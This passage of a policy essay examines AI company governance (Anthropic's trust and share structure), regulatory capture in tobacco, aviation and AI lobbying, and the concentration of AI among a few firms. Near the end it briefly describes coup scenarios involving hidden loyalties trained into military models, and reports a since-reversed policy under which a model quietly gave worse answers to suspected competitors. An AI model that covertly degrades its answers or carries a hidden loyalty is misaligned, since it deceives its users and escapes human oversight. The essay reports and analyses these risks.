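Critics also question the choice of trustees. In late October the four were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They would need technical advice to challenge executives about an unreleased model. Jacobin's *Anthropic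 Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) objects to the trust's ties to the national security world, though Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Department of War suggests that these ties have not made the company obedient.

### What the share listing changed

In November 2026 Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It raised another $26 billion in a private sale, but the new owners got very little control over the company.

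The founders had no special votes before the listing. They gained 50.1% of the general vote through a single Class F share, and the company cannot dilute that vote by issuing more stock. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together the seven own only about a tenth of the company. They also effectively choose the three directors whom the trust does not choose, including one whom outside investors used to elect.

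An investment fund that wants faster releases cannot vote out Anthropic's directors. This supports Amodei's claim, made on the day of the listing, that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment for as long as necessary and "will not bend to either business nor political pressure." He also said the listing strengthened the company's finances and therefore its resolve. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company was still pursuing its "race to the top".

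The argument about finances is stronger than it may sound, because a pause of a few months would probably not bankrupt Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion before the listing and its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter at 11%. At that quarter's rate of spending, it could have gone about two years without selling anything, although its costs will rise as its large commitments for computing power fall due.

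A pause could still cost Anthropic more than the lost sales. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for the company to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The targets are blacked out in the published contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how long a pause would have to last to put that money at risk.

Anthropic's founders and employees also have fortunes in its shares. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion just after the listing, and that the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion. That averages about $44 million per employee, or about $17 million excluding the founders if the estimate includes their shares. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would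 still leave each with about $4 billion at that price.

Roberto Tallarita, who studies corporate governance at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. They cannot vote out the leadership, but they can sell their shares, which makes everyone at Anthropic poorer. Anthropic's share price rose after it announced its training delay, which is weak evidence against Tallarita's prediction. Investors might react very differently to a delay of a year.

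### How the founders could dissolve the trust

Dissolving the trust requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Tallarita and Mowshowitz both describe an override as something founders and employees would do together, although the founders' 50.1% might seem to supply that majority alone. Anthropic has created Class E shares for non-founder employees, which have no financial value but carry votes on a few specified matters.

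Tallarita gives the example of a dispute over whether to delay a very advanced model a couple of months for extra tests. Anthropic's founders and employees could ally against the trustees and take away their control. A similar alliance defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 without any legal right, but Anthropic's rules provide a legal route. The trustees know this, so they might avoid appointing directors who would provoke the founders.

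However, any one founder can block the trust's dissolution. Outside investors cannot dissolve it themselves, even if a delay angers them. If the founders abolished the trust to release a model, they would publicly break the promise on which they built the company's reputation.

The trust should become more powerful as the founders leave. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of them at the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover of the board harder. This would help if the most dangerous decisions were decades away, but Amodei expects them in the next few years, when the founders will probably still be in charge.

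### What public benefit status lets anyone enforce

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law also requires its directors to consider the people the company materially affects. This protects directors who give up profit for safety, because they can tell a court they weighed the public's interests as required.

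But it does not force them to choose safety. Under Delaware law, a decision generally meets the requirement if the directors are informed, have no personal conflict of interest, and reach a conclusion that a person of sound judgement could approve. A board that read a worrying safety report, discussed it and released the model anyway would probably pass. *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) reports experts' view that the structure gives Anthropic wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society.

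Only shareholders, not the public, can sue over how the directors balance profit against other goals. In a private company they need at least 2% of the shares, which in Anthropic's case would have been worth about $19 billion at its May 2026 valuation. In a listed company they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore let far more people bring such a case, since about 24,000 shares at the offer price would be enough. A charity worried about human extinction could buy that many, but so could a hedge fund that thinks the directors have given too little weight to profit.

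The law also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its purpose. The company can choose its own measures and does not need an outside auditor. A charity controls OpenAI, and an attorney general can protect a charity's mission on the public's behalf. Anthropic was never a charity, so no official has comparable power over it.

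### Google DeepMind's attempt

DeepMind's founders sought independence after selling the company to Google in 2014. They spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would limit Google's control over powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. DeepMind depended on Google for money and computing power, and Google had little reason to give up control of a company it already owned. By contrast, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set up their structures while investors still needed the founders' consent.

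| Company | Independent power to say no | Information about danger | Protection from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in November 2023 | The board could dismiss the chief executive | Depended heavily on executives | Strong in law, but gone in four days |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | A Foundation committee can halt a release | The committee reviews safety practices, and its chair observes company board meetings | Investors cannot vote the committee out, but staff could threaten to leave |
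| Anthropic since November 2026 | The trust chooses four of seven directors but cannot halt a release itself | Advance notice of some actions, and outside reviews on request | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve the trust |
| Google DeepMind | No known body independent of Google | No independent body to inform | None |

### Employees as a check

Employees are hard to replace and often know about a danger before the directors do. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. It was small, so Google gave up little money, but the employees made the company accept a limit that its executives had not chosen.

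People who resign alone have much less power. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, left in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products." Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and joined more than 100 people protesting outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. These resignations inform the public, but they also remove cautious people from the company. If enough worried employees leave, those who remain may be less likely to object to the next release.

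In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the policy after the report. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to allow criticism and provide an anonymous way to report risks. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them were legal. Some state laws have since added protection for AI workers.

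Anthropic's employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor. The shares give them votes but no money, so the rule costs a departing employee little. However, an employee who leaves for a more cautious rival can no longer use those votes to defend the trust.

Employees' ordinary shares give them a much stronger reason to stay quiet, since a public warning could lower the share price and make their colleagues poorer too. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, expects the new wealth to raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" inside Anthropic. But money can also make people more independent. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and someone with a few million dollars can afford to resign.

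## How do established interests weaken safety rules?

Unlike boards, trusts and employees, which can restrain an AI company only from the inside, a law can restrain it from outside, unless companies weaken the law or capture the regulator. A captured regulator serves the industry instead of the public.

A good safety rule often benefits millions of people a little and costs a few companies a lot. Suppose a rule would save the public $3 billion and cost five companies $200 million each. Each company has good reason to spend several million on lobbyists. If 300 million people share the savings equally, each gains $10, which is hardly worth an hour spent writing to a politician. The rule may fail even though its benefits are three times its costs.

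The economist Mancur Olson developed this argument in the 1960s and summarised it in *collective action* (Olson, 2008). If a group has n identical members, a member who works for the common interest receives only 1/n of the benefit. In an industry with two companies, each receives half, which may well be worth the effort, and the two can also bargain over who pays. In a group of a million, each member receives almost nothing. Large groups usually organise only if they can offer members something that non-members don't get, such as the insurance that some professional associations provide. Olson points out that there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for consumers.

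Frontier AI has only a few developers, so Olson's theory of collective action predicts that they will lobby effectively, although they do not all want the same rules. Olson also notes that a group member who cares far more than the others may pay for the whole group's effort. A few rich donors who worry about AI do roughly this for the public.

### Suspicion and proof

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) went further than Olson, arguing that industries often seek regulation as well as resist it, and that as a rule it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. The state can keep out new competitors far more cheaply than a company can. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry loads of 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station,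 but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that later scholars learned to see capture too easily. Almost every rule benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

1. A definite account of the public interest, which critics could prove wrong.
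2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Showing that an industry had a motive to capture its regulator does not prove that it did. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway regulator, because it would come to see things the railways' way. Olney was only making a prediction, though scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard for proving capture will miss some real cases, since companies rarely write down their intentions.

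Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which reduces a rule's benefits without eliminating them. They suspect that weak capture is common. If so, the usual remedy is to repair the rule, and abolishing it would often suit the industry. Companies can use their influence to obtain rules or to loosen them. Carpenter and Moss call the loosening corrosive capture, and it is the kind that matters most for AI safeguards.

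Established interests weaken safety rules most visibly through lobbying, campaign donations and lawsuits. Companies also control information, because officials often have to ask the manufacturer how dangerous a product is. People who move from industry into government bring expertise, but officials who hope for a job in industry have a reason not to offend future employers. An understaffed regulator may let companies inspect their own products. All of this can happen without bribery, and without anyone involved thinking they have done wrong.

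### Tobacco and manufactured doubt

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that, among London hospital patients, those with lung cancer were much more likely to smoke. *Regulation Works*, Third Bit's online history of safety rules, recounts that American cigarette companies responded by setting up a research committee. The committee paid scientists, funded studies and told the public that the evidence was inconclusive. Executives knew otherwise, according to internal documents that came out later. A 1969 memo written at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson included the line "Doubt is our product."

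For decades, the companies delayed action by making politicians feel it was too early, and they did not need to win the scientific argument to do this.

| Year | Event in the United States | Years after the 1950 study |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Cigarette companies launch their research committee | 4 |
| 1964 | The Surgeon General reports that smoking causes lung cancer | 14 |
| 1965 | Congress requires a mild warning on packets and bars states from requiring a stronger one | 15 |
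| 1971 | A ban on television and radio advertising takes effect | 21 |
| 1998 | The largest manufacturers settle with 46 states | 48 |
| 2009 | Congress gives the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes | 59 |

In the 1998 settlement, the tobacco companies agreed to pay the states $206 billion over 25 years, limit marketing to minors and close the organisations they had used to spread doubt. When smokers sued, the industry could argue that they had chosen the risk. That defence was weaker against the states, which sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers.

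Tobacco passes Carpenter and Moss's test better than almost any other case, because the documents show what the industry intended. But its usefulness as a guide to AI is limited. The cigarette companies disputed a harm that doctors had already measured, whereas the worst dangers of AI are still forecasts, and many scientists who doubt them are sincere and have no financial stake. The two cases are more alike in that companies hold evidence that outsiders need. Outsiders could at least count lung cancer patients, but they can't test a model that a developer uses only internally unless the developer gives them access.

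### Boeing and delegated inspection

Commercial flying is extremely safe, largely because of strict certification. The Boeing 737 MAX is therefore a good example of how a strong safety system can weaken over time.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it has long authorised employees of the manufacturers to do some of the checking. At first the FAA appointed these employees and they answered to it. Under a system the FAA introduced in the 2000s, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers.

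In 2011 Boeing was about to lose a large order to a new, more efficient Airbus. It decided to put bigger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing also wanted pilots to switch to the new model without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed that training. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, the FAA officials who decided on training did not learn of the change. They agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

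Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, after faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on both planes. The crashes killed 346 people.

After an 18-month investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, a US House committee concluded in September 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing, that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, and that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about problems and not passed them on. In a 2016 survey of these representatives, 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure.

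The evidence that Boeing withheld information from the FAA is stronger than the evidence that the industry had captured the agency. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. A shortage of money also explains part of the failure. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the certification work itself would take 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year. Boeing and other manufacturers had lobbied for more delegation of that work, and Congress expanded it in a law that took effect about three weeks before the first crash. That law cannot explain the failure, because the FAA had already certified the MAX in March 2017.

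An AI regulator would probably find it harder than the FAA to do its own checking, because so many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. A law that required audits but let developers choose and pay the auditors would recreate the incentives that Boeing's inspectors faced.

### Who influences AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) produced the most careful early study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* In early 2024 they interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The experts identified agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in nine.

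Agenda-setting means deciding what the debate is about. Companies told policymakers that regulation would let China win an AI race, or offered their own voluntary practices as the natural starting point for a law. A government expert said that companies like to argue over technical details because they know them better than anyone else. Direct lobbying also grew, with the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rising by 120% in 2023. Industry hired 85% of them. As an example of people moving from government to industry, one interviewee mentioned a top aide to the Senate majority leader who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at the first AI forum the senator organised.

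Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy by then. They mainly feared that rules would be too weak or that there would be none. Interviews are good for finding channels of influence, but they cannot measure how much difference each one makes.

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits, and found 249 instances of 27 patterns that they associate with capture. The most common included the claim that regulation stifles innovation. A company that makes this claim is trying to influence policy, but the claim may be true, and making it does not mean the company has changed a law. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, most of these instances would need further investigation to establish capture.

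*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies influence rules by overwhelming officials with technical material. If they do, their written comments on proposed rules should be full of it. In 2,664 comments to US federal agencies about AI, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that industry overwhelms officials with information through public comments alone. The finding doesn't cover private meetings, which companies would presumably use to influence officials quietly.

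### Laws that changed on the way

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to assess catastrophic risks and be able to shut a model down completely. It covered models that took more than $100 million and 10²⁶ computing operations to train. An early version also covered any model likely to perform as well as those, however little computing power it used. Legislators removed that clause after technology companies and trade associations objected, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on the bill. More than 140 start-ups signed a letter against the bill, and OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it.

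Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing in part that it would not cover smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. The industry had helped create a very similar gap a few months earlier. Still, some opponents were academics and members of Congress who feared the bill would harm open research, and the governor may simply have agreed with them. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law based mainly on disclosure.

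New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's new law. The changes removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Technology companies and investors had lobbied against the original bill, and the changes favored them. But Hochul also had a public argument for the changes, which was that similar rules in two large states make compliance simpler. That argument doesn't easily justify the lower fine, because companies can follow the same rules under different penalties.

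A more ambitious approach is to stop states from making rules at all, which Amodei opposed in 2025. That year the US House of Representatives approved a ten-year freeze on the enforcement of state AI laws, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn, and the news outlet NOTUS reports that both attempts failed because members of both parties opposed them. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

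One national standard could be better than fifty state ones, especially for small companies, but freezing state AI rules without federal rules to replace them amounts to deregulation. Carpenter and Moss list this among the tactics favoured in corrosive capture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, federal regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks, and the mortgage crisis began a few years later.

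In Europe, delay has been more effective than repeal. Dozens of large European companies asked the EU in July 2025 to postpone parts of its AI Act for two years. In November, the European Commission proposed moving the main duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, with even more time for AI built into regulated products. EU lawmakers later agreed to a delay. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and this was the official reason for the delay. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing the bodies that write those standards. This is very thin evidence that the industry caused the delay, and the minutes of those bodies would be the place to start looking for more.

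### Campaign money in 2026

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who was elected. The largest group was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections). By February 2026, donors including the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had given it $50 million (Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected*, 2026). By June it had raised more than $100 million (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). It supported candidates who favoured light regulation and one national framework.

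An opposing network, Public First, supports safety rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit that opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards, WYSU (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June groups in favour of safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, so the contest was less one-sided than Olson's theory would suggest.

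The two networks spent $21.3 million on a single congressional primary in New York, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Alex Bores, who helped write the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, ran in the primary and lost. The race was crowded, so the money may not have decided it, but other legislators will have noticed the spending and his defeat.

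The industry groups did poorly in the November midterms. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries together. By the morning after the election, their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The groups still had many victories, but White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) attributes their winning streak to races they were always going to win. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI groups' largest bet of the general election failed in that state and that most of the Republicans they supported lost.

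Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so most of those Republicans would probably have lost whatever the AI groups did. The news site Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The results show that the industry could not buy the Congress it wanted, but they do not prove that voters punished it.

Campaign money can also influence legislators without changing an election result. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by late October and still held $34 million. A legislator thinking of proposing a strict AI law in 2027 has to consider how the group might spend the rest. This influence is very hard to detect, because its effect would be that legislators don't introduce a bill.

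### The worry that safety rules protect incumbents

Companies may try to weaken rules, but Stigler's theory suggests that large companies might also welcome them, because rules keep out competitors. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for a common alliance between people who support a rule on moral grounds and businesses that profit from it. Baptists had moral reasons to support laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, and bootleggers supported the laws because they closed legal competitors for a day. Politicians could quote the Baptists in public and take money from the bootleggers.

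Critics make the same accusation about AI. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to consider licences for the most powerful models, and a month later Andreessen used Yandle's phrase against AI executives who call for regulation. A company with hundreds of lawyers can afford a licence more easily than one with ten employees. According to Conversable Economist (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman found this effect even in rules that may do good on balance. Large drug companies cope better than small ones with the cost of proving that medicines are safe, and many small American banks closed after the reforms of 2010. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that lawmakers who know little about AI will ask the dominant companies for advice, so a new rule may create an opportunity for capture.

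There are good reasons to doubt that the main danger in AI is companies using regulation to limit competition. Wei and colleagues heard about this in only three of their interviews, and one expert thought that barriers to entry made no sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars. That expense already keeps small companies out. SB 1047 exempted cheaper models, and the RAISE Act applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Political bargaining does not always favour the largest companies either. In Stigler's own data on oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%. Andreessen's accusation also served his interests, since he invests in AI start-ups and later helped fund a campaign against strict rules.

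The best test case is Amodei's June 2026 proposal for mandatory testing, modelled on the FAA's treatment of aircraft. It would require testing every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could block a model that failed, subject to protections against political favouritism.

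Anthropic could benefit from such a law because it already runs many of these tests and would have less to change than a careless rival. But the law would also apply to Anthropic's own models, which are among the most capable and so among the most likely to fail. Even if the law protected the leading companies, it might still make people safer, since fewer competitors and a common rule reduce the danger in most of the race models. The 737 MAX case raises a more serious objection. Any private testers would need to be independent of the developers, and the government would need enough experts of its own to notice when a test was poor.

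### How to tell whose interest a company is serving

A company's public statements are poor evidence of its motives, because self-interested and public-spirited companies would say the same things. Its private requests are better evidence. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Legislatures could make such differences easier to check by publishing the amendments each company requests.

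It also helps to check whether a company that supports regulation in general still supports it when legislators propose a specific bill. Altman asked for licences in 2023, but in 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Brockman helped to fund the largest campaign against strict state laws, then joined Altman in proposing shared limits on AI capability in November 2026. He may sincerely prefer an agreement among companies to a patchwork of state laws, though a sceptic would point out that he could withdraw from an agreement more easily than he could avoid a law.

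Anthropic's record is more consistent, though imperfect. It asked California to soften SB 1047, including the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and then said that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It later supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, which mostly require disclosures that it was already making. An expert in Wei and colleagues' study expected a large company to do this, turning its existing practices into law so that competitors would have to pay to catch up. The power to block releases would burden Anthropic more than disclosure rules do, so supporting that power is better evidence that the company is sincere, provided that its support lasts while Congress argues about the details.

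A company's position on the details of a rule also helps show whether it wants safety or protection from competitors. A company that wants safety should accept exemptions for small developers whose models pose little danger, and a regulator with its own budget and testers. One seeking protection would prefer expensive requirements that it can easily meet, with industry experts deciding what counts as compliance. People with nothing to gain, such as academics without industry funding, can say whether a requirement reduces the danger enough to justify the cost.

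A company's motives help predict how it will behave when negotiations get difficult, but they do not determine whether a rule is good. Volvo let all other manufacturers use its three-point seat belt patent for free, partly because it wanted to sell its own cars as safe, and that motive did not make the belts less effective.

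## Does the concentration of AI in a few companies make safeguards harder to impose?

In most race models, AI is less dangerous when fewer developers compete. But a company with few competitors may become so important to a country's economy and army that the government hesitates to restrain it.

### How concentrated is AI?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models on sale. Few others can afford to compete. Andy Konwinski, co-founder of the software company Databricks, writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars to train.

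A few companies also own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, gets about half of its data-centre revenue from four or five customers.

The leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of this capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world total. Epoch AI thinks the combined share could grow much larger within a few years.

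The American economy depends heavily on the AI boom. In October 2026, 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The list is generous, since it includes eight utilities. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, compared this share with earlier booms and found that only nineteenth-century railways peaked higher. The investment bank Jefferies attributed $193 billion (44%) of the $438 billion growth in US output over the first three quarters of 2025 to AI investment, according to Open Magazine's *AI Investment Collapse Could Expose US Economy to Shock*. The net contribution is smaller if that figure includes imported equipment, because national output excludes imports.

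### How size becomes power over the rules

Officials may reject a safety rule because they fear it would cause a market crash. President Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei, Altman and Musk favoured in September 2026. In public he talked mostly about China, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Insiders told the New York Times that in private he feared a pause could bring down the wider economy, according to Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026).

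If the insiders are right, the economy's dependence on AI protected fast development even when the heads of three leading developers asked for restraint. But other executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, told Trump that keeping ahead of China mattered more than safeguards. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) lists the booming stock market as only one of several things that attract Trump to AI. *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Trump said he was considering tighter controls. The economy depended on AI then too, so this dependence does not by itself determine whether safeguards are imposed.

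The fear of a crash may also be exaggerated. Companies listed on America's Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November 2026. Prices partly recovered, and the Bank of England found no significant effect on broader markets, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). A rule that delayed one model by a few months would probably do less damage than that, though a long compulsory pause might do more. The bank estimates that the five largest data-centre companies and their peers have debts and other commitments of more than $4 trillion, which could come under strain if investors expected less revenue from AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so officials cannot easily tell how much a given rule would cost.

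Dependence can also discourage officials from discussing the risk. A draft report by US Treasury analysts found that AI firms are more deeply entrenched in the economy than internet companies were in the 1990s, though also more profitable. The analysts expected a downturn to slow growth but to cause less of an immediate crash than the one that followed the dotcom boom. A Treasury spokesperson dismissed the draft as unvetted, according to NOTUS's *Treasury Has an Internal Report Warning About the Dangers*. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly dismissed systemic risks from the AI boom (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*).

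Yet the same official, Bessent, had reportedly become more open to regulating AI, in a cabinet divided over the issue, according to an Atlantic report cited in Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* gives one reason, the risk of an AI-assisted attack on Fedwire, a system for moving money between banks. Fedwire carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and an attack on it could cause a financial crisis. Economic dependence therefore gives officials a motive to support safeguards against hacking while they resist a slowdown.

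Governments may also need the companies for defence, but when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it could punish the company partly because OpenAI was ready to supply it instead. Having several suppliers gave the government more leverage, which it used against a safeguard. The government has also stopped a release. Lawfare reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.

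Regulators' lack of expertise is a more persistent problem. In September the White House had no single official in charge of coordinating AI policy, and several people working on AI security had recently left, according to Raw Story's summary. The government largely caused these gaps itself. Breaking up the companies would not fill them, and would create more developers to inspect.

Concentration makes it harder for outsiders to learn what regulators need to know. Konwinski writes that universities have essentially no access to state-of-the-art systems, although their research made many of those systems possible. He also describes a policy under which Anthropic's model could quietly give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing AI. Researchers' objections led Anthropic to reverse the policy, but the researchers first had to find out about it.

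### What happens if institutions stop needing people?

In the long run, AI could weaken the public's influence over governments and companies alike. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could end in an existential catastrophe without any AI rebelling. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
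2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute in most of these roles.
3. Competition will push companies and states to use the substitute, even if their leaders have doubts.
4. People who lose influence over one institution will find it harder to defend their influence over the others. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on changing the law.

Most technical safeguards would not help, because each AI might do exactly what its owner asked.

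The first premise probably gives too little weight to law and morality. Democracies spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote and that workers expect to become pensioners, but people without jobs can vote too. People would also have years to tax AI profits or acquire a share of them. This would protect them only if they acted while their votes still had influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies another assumption they share, that technical progress continues uninterrupted. That is doubtful if the institutions that supply electricity and chips and maintain order are themselves decaying.

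Some states that live off oil revenue neglect their citizens, because the money arrives whether or not the citizens are healthy and educated. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI that replaces workers to have the same effect on any government or company that profits from it.

Suppose a government spends $1 billion on schools, which raises people's lifetime wages by $5 billion. At a 30% tax rate, it gets back $1.5 billion. If AI takes over much of the work and the same schools raise wages by only $1 billion, the government gets back $300 million. A government that cares only about revenue would stop paying for the schools.

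Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it saved much of the revenue for its citizens, so the curse may depend on the institutions a country has before the money arrives. The comparison between oil and AI also assumes that the owners of AI can keep prices high. If many companies sell similar models, competition lowers prices and customers receive much of the gain. Others object that AI able to replace nearly all workers would already be powerful enough to escape human control, and that this danger would come first.

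A small group might also use AI to seize power deliberately, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or warn others. A leader with AI systems that obey only him would need far fewer people. Someone at an AI developer could also train a hidden loyalty into models that the army later buys, or keep for himself the best systems for planning and hacking.

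This plan has more obstacles than the gradual scenarios. The group would have to control physical force as well as software, and armies can keep people in charge of their weapons. Rivals with similar models might also detect the plot. That protection is fairly strong while the leading developers are only a few months apart, but would disappear if one pulled far ahead. A merger of all the leading developers would end the race but make a seizure of power easier.

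### The case for a few large companies

A regulator can inspect three developers more thoroughly than thirty. It can also reach most of the world's computing power through five owners, who could report unusually large training runs. Agreements are also easier with fewer companies, because if every company checks every other, five companies need ten pairs of checks and 50 companies need 1,225.

Large companies can also pay for more of the harm they cause. Anthropic's cash before its listing would have covered about two thirds of the $200 billion accident in the earlier example, so it has more to lose than a start-up does, and more reason to buy a safeguard.

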